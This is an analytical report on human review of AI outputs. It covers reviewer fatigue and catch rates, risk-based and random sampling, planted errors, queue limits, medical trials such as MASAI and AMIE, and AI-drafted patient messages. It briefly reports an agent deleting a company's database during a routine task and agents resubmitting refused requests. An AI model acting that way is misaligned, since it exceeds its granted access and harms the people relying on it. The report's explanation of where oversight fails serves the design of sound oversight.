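As a rough comparison, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 70% over 50 prompts. In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 loses 50% by that point and one with a capacity of 10 loses 80%, so the assumed decline is about the right size. But the starting level is far too high, because the testers began at about 17% and the model begins at 100%. Multiplying the whole curve by 0.17 would not change the safest share to escalate, but a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would then catch only about 10% of dangerous actions at the best setting and 7% when everything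 is escalated. With reviewers that weak, giving them better information or a better automatic check would matter far more than finding the perfect escalation rate.

### Whether delays, smaller batches or breaks help

The model also has no term for rest. Fatigue in the model depends only on the number of reviews, so 100 reviews in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 100 spread over a month. Someone designing a delayed channel would want to know whether a break restores attention.

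No experiment on AI outputs appears to have varied how long the outputs wait, how many a person reviews in one sitting or when that person rests, and then measured the catch rate. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) comes closest. It studies how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a task of many steps, compared with a single confirmation at the end. This changes how much work each decision covers, but it doesn't test someone working through a queue. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer, in which the strategy affected how many problem actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them.

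Evidence from other fields on whether breaks help is mixed. In one of the laboratory studies that Klein and Feltmate review, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study in which screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time detected the same share of fake threats as those who worked for up to an hour with the option of a break. In breast screening, experts who had just returned from a break called back more women who turned out to be healthy. Scheduled breaks seem more useful where the task sets the pace than where people can slow down or stop when they want to.

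*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends enforced breaks and task rotation for people who oversee agents, and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often as they tire. These proposals still need testing. Rest can also only restore reviewers to their earlier performance. Even if a break had completely refreshed Anthropic's testers, it would only have brought them back to about 17%.

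Delayed review can help by letting reviewers choose when to work and for how long, as the mammogram readers did, but making them wait before each click probably won't help.

### What kept eight tutors reading

The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues, who reviewed students' chats with an AI assistant, had that freedom and found the workload manageable, but after six weeks they called the work tiring, boring and tedious. They also brought it up less and less in weekly meetings. One tutor objected that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Faas and colleagues suggest that delayed review is boring because it is repetitive, whereas live monitoring is boring because little happens.

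In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software in several ways. Three changes stood out in the discussions that followed:

- Tutors could filter the conversations, for example by length, and so pick the ones they wanted to read.
- They could share interesting conversations with each other. Several had already been doing this through private channels.
- The assistant itself changed. The researchers turned the tutors' feedback so far into new instructions, which told it to explain less context and give away less in its hints.

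Afterwards, all but one of the tutors reported feeling more competent at the task. Seeing the assistant change also gave them a clearer idea of what the reviews were for, though they still doubted whether any particular comment made a difference. Better software couldn't determine what counted as a bad answer. The tutors noticed that they sometimes gave contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard.

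Eight people used the new version for about three weeks, so the study can only suggest what might keep reviewers engaged. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found, and interested reviewers can still miss mistakes. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing feature best, but the filter has a drawback as a safety measure. They used it to find the most stimulating conversations, so they were less likely to read a bad explanation in a dull one.

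## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

The tutors read whichever conversations interested them. A team that can't read everything needs a better way to choose, and the main methods miss different errors.

| Basis for choosing | What goes in | What it decides | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes and reversibility | The kind of action, the sum involved, whether anyone can undo it | Which actions wait for a person | Small errors that add up, and actions whose stakes someone misjudged |
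| Risk score | The output, scored by an automatic check | Which outputs get a reviewer, or a second one | Errors that the check scores as safe |
| Random sample | A list of all outputs | How often the system seems to go wrong | Nearly every error outside the sample |
| Plan or finished result | The agent's plan, or the completed work | Whether a whole task goes ahead, or whether someone accepts the result | Steps that depart from the plan, and side effects that the result doesn't show |

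### Stakes and reversibility

The shop could hold every refund above £50 and every action an employee can't reverse, and let the rest go through. A simple program can apply this rule because it doesn't have to judge whether a reply is correct.

The rule depends on someone having classified the actions correctly. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine task in a test environment, so a rule based on the task's description would have let the deletion through, while one based on what the agent's access token could reach would have held it for review. A threshold also leaves every action below it unreviewed, however often those actions happen.

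A stakes rule treats all large refunds alike, even though most are correct, and a risk score doesn't account for the cost of an error. Suppose one reply has a 10% chance of being wrong with £5 at stake, and another has a 1% chance with £400 at stake. The expected losses are 50p and £4, so the employee should start with the £400 reply, even though it is less likely to be wrong. If reviews take different amounts of time, the employee should start with the one that prevents the most expected loss per minute, counting only losses that a later review couldn't recover.

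### A risk score in breast screening

The best evidence on risk-based allocation comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

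The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and after a first look at the images they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas. The system also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women in that group for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

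Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported interim results for the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, the cancers were heavily concentrated in the top score:

| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
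| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the standard group. Lång and colleagues counted readings, not hours, so the time saved could be less than 44% if the remaining readings took longer.

In the final results, screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it led to at most 20% more of these cancers, and the upper end of the range was just within that limit.

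The detection figures need careful interpretation because they give the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the ones that appeared afterwards. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade, non-invasive cancers, which is somewhat reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

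It also didn't test the allocation rule by itself. The radiologists in the AI group could see the AI's scores and marks, which may have contributed more to the extra detections than the choice of who got a second reading. They didn't always follow the AI, though, and recalled only 38.9% of the women whose examinations it had flagged as extra high risk.

### Why the result may not carry over to AI-written output

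In the trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The AI decided only which mammograms got a second reader. If the shop's employee reads only the 64 replies that the automatic check escalates, nobody reads the other 936. The trial provides no evidence that this would be safe.

Even a good risk score can be weak on the cases that people miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a retrospective analysis in which 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening had the top score, compared with only 40% of those that appeared between screenings. The 40% figure makes the score look a little worse than it is, because some of the later cancers weren't visible at screening. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20–30% of such cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

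Mammography is also an unusually good setting for a risk score. The score only has to predict whether the woman has cancer, and a biopsy or two years of follow-up settles most cases. The developers had more than 200,000 examinations for training and testing. A letter written by a language model can contain a false fact, omit a warning or promise something the company can't deliver, and often nobody finds out. If a language model also checks the letter, it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote it. The letters also change whenever the company switches to a new model, while mammograms from the same machines stay much the same.

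Sánchez reviewed trials of AI support for doctors and found benefits in narrow detection tasks, such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy. The one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis found no significant benefit. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. This trial used an old model and tested advice, not the allocation of reviewers, so it is only indirect evidence. But it shows that a team can't infer from an AI system's accuracy how well people will work with it.

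### What a random sample can show

A random sample offers little protection. If an employee reads 10% of replies before they go out, about 90% of the errors go out unread. But the sample includes some outputs that every other rule skips, so reviewers can use it to estimate how many errors those rules miss.

The shop's check passes 936 replies a day, five of them wrong. Suppose the employee reads ten of the passed replies each day, chosen at random. This takes an hour, but the replies can be sent before they are read because the purpose is measurement, so the employee can read them whenever the queue is empty. After 20 working days the sample contains 200 replies, with about one error expected. If the employee finds one, the estimate is about 94 errors among all the replies passed in that time, or nearly five a day.

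The employee also has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors at all. To see what a clean sample proves, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With a higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. For all but very small samples, the answer is close to

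3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 200 clean replies, the limit is 1.5%, which would be 14 wrong replies a day among the 936. Since the check stops 15 a day, its catch rate could be as low as 52%. Twenty days without finding an error would therefore leave the shop unsure whether its check misses almost none of the wrong replies or nearly half.

Small random samples also give unreliable estimates of how well a check or reviewer detects errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling more heavily from the risky groups gives a more stable estimate, but the team then has to weight each group by how common it is among all the items.

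### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports, based on the company's announcement, that the amount of review falls in stages. The last two columns apply the 3/*n* rule, assuming the reviewers find no errors.

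| Stage | What physicians review | Limit on the error rate if they catch every error | Limit if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% | 6% |
| Up to the 500th patient | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | Depends on the number sampled | Twice as high |

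The limits double in the last column because a reviewer with a catch rate of *d* finds errors at a rate of only *p* × *d*. The upper limit on *p* is then

3 / (*d* × *n*)

The pilot's figures mean little without an estimate of how often physicians catch errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If physicians caught errors at that rate, 100 clean cases would rule out only error rates above about 22%, though there is no reason to think physicians would do that badly.

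Reviewing an AI's outputs after they are used, rather than before, doesn't weaken the evidence about its accuracy. A physician who reads one of its prescriptions a week after it was issued can learn as much as one who reads it beforehand, but too late to protect that patient.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These targets are less demanding than they sound. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the long-run disagreement rate could still be about 10%. Disagreement isn't always error, since two competent doctors can prefer different treatments. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500.

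In the third stage, the number of prescriptions sampled matters more than the percentage. Suppose the AI starts making mistakes in 2% of prescriptions. If it issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, the sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake. If it issues 200, the sample of 20 has only a 33% chance. Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch mistakes that patients notice, but not a treatment that fails without the patient noticing.

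The 3/*n* rule also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence about another. Clean results for acne would be little evidence that an AI prescribes safely for depression.

This matters for Utah's older pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, instead describes review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If 250 cases in total had no errors, the upper limit on the average error rate would be 1.2%,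 but the rate for a rarely prescribed class could be far higher. The 1.2% limit would apply to every class separately only if each had 250 cases without an error.

When Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend that pilot, the state replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). Nolla's 12-month agreement with the state forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), which gives Nolla a reason to look for mistakes even when the sample is small.

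### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A team can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers stop. Suppose the shop plants 20 wrong replies over a month and the employee stops 15. The estimated catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Narrowing that range to about ten points either side of the estimate would take roughly 70 planted replies. The shop could then use the catch rate to correct its other figures. For example, if the employee reviews 100 replies and finds no errors, a 75% catch rate raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to 4%.

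The software has to withdraw each planted reply after the employee's decision so that no customer receives it. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, so the shop can reuse past mistakes. Planted errors can't measure how well reviewers catch a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

Planting too many errors makes reviewers look better than they are, because people are more likely to notice a problem when it is common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They detected 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% when radiologists had read the same images in ordinary screening. They also raised far more false alarms, correctly clearing 67% of the healthy women instead of 98%. Adding one planted error a day to the shop's 64 escalated replies would hardly change the error rate, since 15 are already wrong.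 Adding one to the ten randomly sampled replies would make errors nearly 20 times as common, and the measured catch rate would apply only while the shop kept planting them.

If two people independently review the same outputs, as in the first stage of Nolla's pilot, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose one physician finds six errors, the other finds four, and three are on both lists. The second physician found half of the six errors on the first physician's list, so the four on the second list are probably about half of the total. That suggests eight errors, of which the two physicians found seven. The method assumes that they miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true total is higher.

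### Reviewing the plan or the finished result

For a long task, a person can approve the plan at the start or inspect the result at the end instead of judging every step. Suppose the shop asks an agent to update the returns policy on 200 product pages. An employee who had to approve each edit separately could easily start approving them by habit. If the agent first lists the pages it will change and the wording it will use, the employee can spot in a few minutes any products that have a different returns policy.

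Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, though partly as a matter of taste. But after a plan is approved, the agent may meet something unexpected and do something else. The approval protects the shop only if software compares the agent's actions with the plan and stops the agent when they differ. In this case, the software could block edits to any page that wasn't on the approved list.

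Unlike the plan, the finished pages let the employee read what customers would see. But they don't show whether the agent also copied customer data to an outside service while making them. If the pages are already public, the inspection is a later review. If the agent prepares them as drafts instead, the inspection becomes a prior review with little extra work, and the employee can check the riskiest pages and a random sample of the rest before publishing.

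### Slowing the AI when reviewers fall behind

Any of these rules can select more work than the reviewers can handle. The team could then quietly review less, or it could limit how much the AI produces. A common limit is to cap the number of items awaiting review and pause new work when the queue is full.

The shop's reviewer handles ten replies an hour, so if 9.5 arrived each hour, the average wait would be 114 minutes. If the system accepted no new replies while ten were waiting or under review, it would turn away about 7% of them, and the average wait for the rest would fall to about 24 minutes. The last two figures come from the standard formula for a queue with limited room, which assumes that refused replies don't come back.

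That assumption often fails with agents, which may resubmit a refused request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that unlimited retries add load just when capacity has fallen, and recommends admission limits and capacity reserved for recovery. If the agent finishes its work and holds it until there is room, the backlog still exists but is harder to see. The agent has to stop producing work that needs review or switch to tasks that don't.

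A company can easily pause an agent that is tidying old code. But customers keep writing in, so limiting AI replies means that they wait longer or that employees answer some of them without the AI.

Limits also help when review comes after release. If the shop allows at most 500 unread released replies, and 2% of replies are wrong, it will have about ten undetected mistakes when it reaches the limit. Without a limit, five working days of staff illness would let 100 mistakes accumulate, and the chances of recovering the money would fall in the meantime. Reid and colleagues warn of oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene, and an automatic limit doesn't rely on an overloaded reviewer to notice the problem.

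## Medical consultations and drafted patient messages

Doctors already sign off on prescriptions and referrals that junior colleagues propose, so reviewing an AI's advice before it reaches the patient fits into medicine more easily than into most fields. Researchers have tried this kind of review in simulated consultations, and many hospitals use it for AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

### A consultation split in two

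In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google's AMIE that questions patients in a live text chat but withholds the diagnosis and treatment plan until a doctor has reviewed them.

1. **Taking the history.** AMIE asks about symptoms, medicines and past illnesses. It draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks further questions to narrow the list down.
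2. **Checking for advice.** Before each reply goes out, an automatic check looks for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to this patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts.
3. **Writing up the case.** AMIE summarises the conversation for the patient to confirm. It then writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
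4. **Review.** A doctor reads the note, with the full transcript alongside, and edits whatever needs changing. The doctor then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The last step is an approval gate. A patient who asks during the chat whether they could have cancer is told only that AMIE can't discuss specific possibilities yet.

Actors played the patients in 60 written scenarios, going through each one once with AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who in the US often work under a doctor's supervision). Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write up the case. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and another 19 rated the results.

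| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, according to an automatic rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

AMIE's lapses into giving advice were mild. In one, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The 90% figure is less exact than it looks, because only one rater judged each conversation. When three people labelled earlier AMIE conversations for medical advice, they agreed on only 80% of the turns.

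The comparison with human clinicians favours AMIE because doctors learn to discuss diagnoses as they take a history, and those in the study had not been trained to avoid doing so. Vedadi and colleagues, who work for Google's parent company, warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

### What the reviewing doctors added

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Vedadi and colleagues argue that their design removes the bottleneck of clinician availability. No doctor has to be free when the patient wants to talk, but each case still takes about 60% as much doctor time as a consultation. A clinic that used AMIE to double its consultations would therefore need about 20% more doctor hours.

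The reviewing doctors' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnosis in four of 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. But their edits generally improved the human clinicians' diagnoses.

This could happen even if the doctors treated every case alike. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the diagnoses are right to begin with, that a reviewer spoils a right one with probability *a*, and that they correct a wrong one with probability *b*. Review then raises the number of right diagnoses only if

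(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *a*

The early-career doctors got 53% right, so for review to improve accuracy, the reviewer has to be only slightly more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis (*b*) than to spoil a right one (*a*). AMIE got 82% right, so *b* has to be about 4.5 times *a*. If a better model got 95% right, *b* would have to be 19 times *a*. This calculation simplifies the study, in which raters graded diagnoses on a scale, but it suggests that reviewers should become more reluctant to change a diagnosis as the AI improves.

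Vedadi and colleagues offer several other explanations. The reviewers had no training in the task. Some of their edits served purposes the raters weren't scoring, such as billing, and many shortened AMIE's long notes. Doctors also disagree, so an edit that one considers an improvement may look like a mistake to another.

The raters judged only half of the final decisions on AMIE's cases appropriate. They thought the doctor hadn't edited the message properly in 43.3% of cases and that there was too little information in 6.7%. But they rated the overall quality of the consultation poor or worse in 20% of AMIE's cases, compared with 25% and 35% in the two human groups.

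A reviewer can protect more than diagnostic quality. AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did. One note omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so downplayed an inflamed gallbladder. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the reviewers consistently corrected such details. They also often added advice to seek more urgent care, for both AMIE and the human clinicians.

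That last kind of edit shows a weakness of the delay. The rule against individual advice covers referrals and tests as well as diagnoses, so on a strict reading AMIE couldn't tell someone with chest pain to go to hospital. If the warning is added only when a doctor edits the message, the patient gets it after the wait. The actors didn't get sicker in the meantime, so the study couldn't measure how much harm a late warning would do.

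### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses so that they could discuss them with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing and could stop it, so the study tested live supervision rather than delayed approval.

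The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 3% of similar conversations could still need stopping, and more if supervisors miss some dangerous ones. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients with mental health complaints or known pregnancies.

The supervisors spoke to three patients. They needed to ask one questions to rule out a possible emergency and tell another when to seek emergency care. With the third, they corrected an error by AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. A patient might need the first two kinds of help before a delayed reviewer reaches the case.

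The study also included a delayed step, in which the patient's doctor was supposed to read AMIE's summary or transcript before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors reported having had no chance to do so. Research staff had to email the documents by hand, which a link to the clinic's records would avoid. Some doctors also found it inefficient to receive the material outside their usual preparation time, because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once.

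AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters who compared AMIE's treatment plans with the doctors' found no significant difference in safety, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a stronger test, a trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health that will compare AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

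### Mistakes that doctors leave in drafted replies

Hospitals already use delayed review for a simpler job, answering patients' messages. When a patient writes through the clinic's website or app, a language model drafts a reply, which a clinician can edit or replace with their own. More than 100 US health systems use generative AI in this way, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Patients already waited hours or days for answers before AI, so the review need not lengthen the wait.

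In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment on whether doctors notice mistakes in such drafts. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 drafts in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

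The physicians caught about a third of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. That is well above the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment but poor for professionals working in their own field. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Even so, 90% of the physicians trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

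Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft and still left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been wrong about these physicians.

The blood clot and the ketoacidosis are hard to catch because the draft's error is an omission. A stomach bug is a sensible explanation for a vomiting child, and nothing in a reply about stomach bugs looks false. To notice the danger, the physician has to work out the diagnosis from the patient's message, which the draft appears to have done already.

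The 33% is a rough figure because it comes from 20 physicians and four errors. Doctors might take more care with real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so doctors might miss more in practice if faulty drafts are less common there.

It is harder to establish how often real drafts are dangerous. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors caught a third of those, almost five in every 100 replies would still be dangerous. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4, but their remaining errors could be harder for a reviewer to spot.

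### Why staff ignore most of the drafts

In everyday work, clinicians are less inclined to accept whatever the software offers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 staff at a large New York health system over about ten months. The staff used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%.

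The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had extra text on their screens even when no reply was going out. Using drafts did cut turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Those figures imply a turnaround of about five minutes, so the saving seems to be in the time staff spend handling a message and would hardly shorten a wait of a day or more.

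*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital, which recorded how they spent their time. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases but kept a meaningful part of it in only about a quarter of all replies. The table compares replies that started from the AI's draft with those that started from a blank page.

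| | Blank page | Draft largely kept |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from last viewing the message to starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Median time from starting the reply to sending it | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Median total time | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Median length of the reply | 34 words | 54 words |

The clinicians spent less time writing but more time before they started, presumably because they had a draft to read. The difference in total time was not statistically significant, but patients received longer answers.

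The US trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed had broadly similar results. In one, access to drafts increased reading time and did not change reply time. In another, clinicians saved no time but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In a third, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

That 2.6% is far below the share of faulty drafts that Biro's physicians sent untouched, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Biro and colleagues gave every physician a draft to deal with, whereas clinicians in a real inbox can ignore it. A low rate of use also doesn't prove that clinicians are good at finding errors. They may reject a safe draft because it is too long or doesn't sound like them, and accept a dangerous draft because it sounds like something they would write.

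### How much editing a draft would need

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to estimate the editing work without watching anyone edit. They started with 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a hospital system served by Dartmouth's researchers. They used most of these to train models and ran their tests on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

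For each test message, an automatic judge compared the AI's draft with a clinician's reply and measured how much the clinician would have to delete from the draft and how much they would have to add. Drafts from the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' text matched anything in the clinician's reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

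The AI's result looks less poor when compared with a human's. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24%. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from differences between clinicians, not from mistakes by the model. The method probably also overstates the editing needed, because it counts a harmless extra sentence as a deletion even though a busy doctor might leave it in.

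The difference in content between the drafts and the clinicians' replies matters more for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

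Instructions and training that focused on these themes made the models ask more questions. The researchers haven't yet measured how long doctors spend on the edits. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it, and warns that editing 75% might take longer than writing from scratch. By the study's measure, even the best drafts leave doctors with about three quarters of the work.

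### When waiting is the danger

A patient may get worse while waiting for a reviewed answer. Health systems, including the US system for veterans, tell patients not to use written messages for emergencies, but some do anyway. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* found an urgent medical matter in three of 70 message threads from the veterans' system, and contrasts such urgent needs with response times of 24 to 72 hours. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%.

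Patients can't always tell that a problem is urgent. A clinician interviewed for *Insecure messaging* described people who mention only in passing that they get chest pains whenever they climb the stairs. Primary care clinicians who were given an invented message about chest pain agreed that they should telephone the patient, and nearly all of their written replies advised the patient to go to an emergency department. In *Patient Perspectives on Portal-Based Anxiety and Depression Screening in HIV Care*, one patient described needing to talk to a doctor right away, failing to get through by phone, and hearing back from the online system two or three days later.

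None of these studies counted how many patients were harmed by slow replies, so the size of the risk is unknown. But a rough calculation shows how it could outweigh the benefit of review. Suppose 1% of AI drafts contain a dangerous error and doctors catch a third of these errors. Holding 1,000 replies for review would then prevent about three dangerous errors. If 4% of patients have an urgent problem, 40 of those 1,000 would be waiting with one. If the wait seriously harmed even one in ten of them, or four people, the delay would do more damage than the review prevented.

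This assumes that an immediate AI reply would have sent the urgent patients to hospital. The AI mistook ketoacidosis for a stomach bug in one draft, so its reply might not have done that, and prompt but wrong reassurance could be worse than no reply.

A clinic can avoid much of this conflict by handling urgency separately from advice. An automatic check could read each message on arrival, tell anyone with alarming symptoms how to get emergency help, and move them to the front of the queue, while everyone else's advice waits for a doctor. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary phone call or, at worst, trip to hospital. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, mention one live system that sorted messages automatically and reduced response times, but caution that much of the other research on sorting has used past records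 or small pilots. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes growing interest in such tools at clinics for low-income patients, which often lack the staff to sort messages by hand.

Review can be fast when someone is on duty. In *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review*, cancer patients in England reported their symptoms through an app. During staffed hours, which were nine to five on weekdays, clinicians reviewed 66 of 69 serious alerts on the same day, with a median first response of 47 minutes. A review queue with the same hours and no other cover would leave a message sent at 5 p.m. on Friday unread for 64 hours.

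Two patients in that service reported no problems in the morning and went to hospital later the same day, one with acute abdominal pain and the other with a fever and a dangerously low white blood cell count. A doctor who approves a reply in the evening to a patient's morning message could guard against such changes by listing the new symptoms that would alter the advice.

The French company Alan has chosen a shorter delay. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate every reply from Alan's medical chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The deadline limits how long a mistake can go uncorrected, but Alan has to keep enough doctors available to meet it.

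### California's exemption for reviewed messages

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages about administrative matters, such as appointments and bills, are exempt. Messages that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed are also exempt, which gives providers a legal reason to have AI-written messages reviewed.

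There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A doctor who approves a message takes professional responsibility for it, and a clinic that wants to avoid the notice has to involve a qualified person. Without the exemption, a clinic would have to attach the same notice to a carefully corrected reply as to one that nobody had checked.

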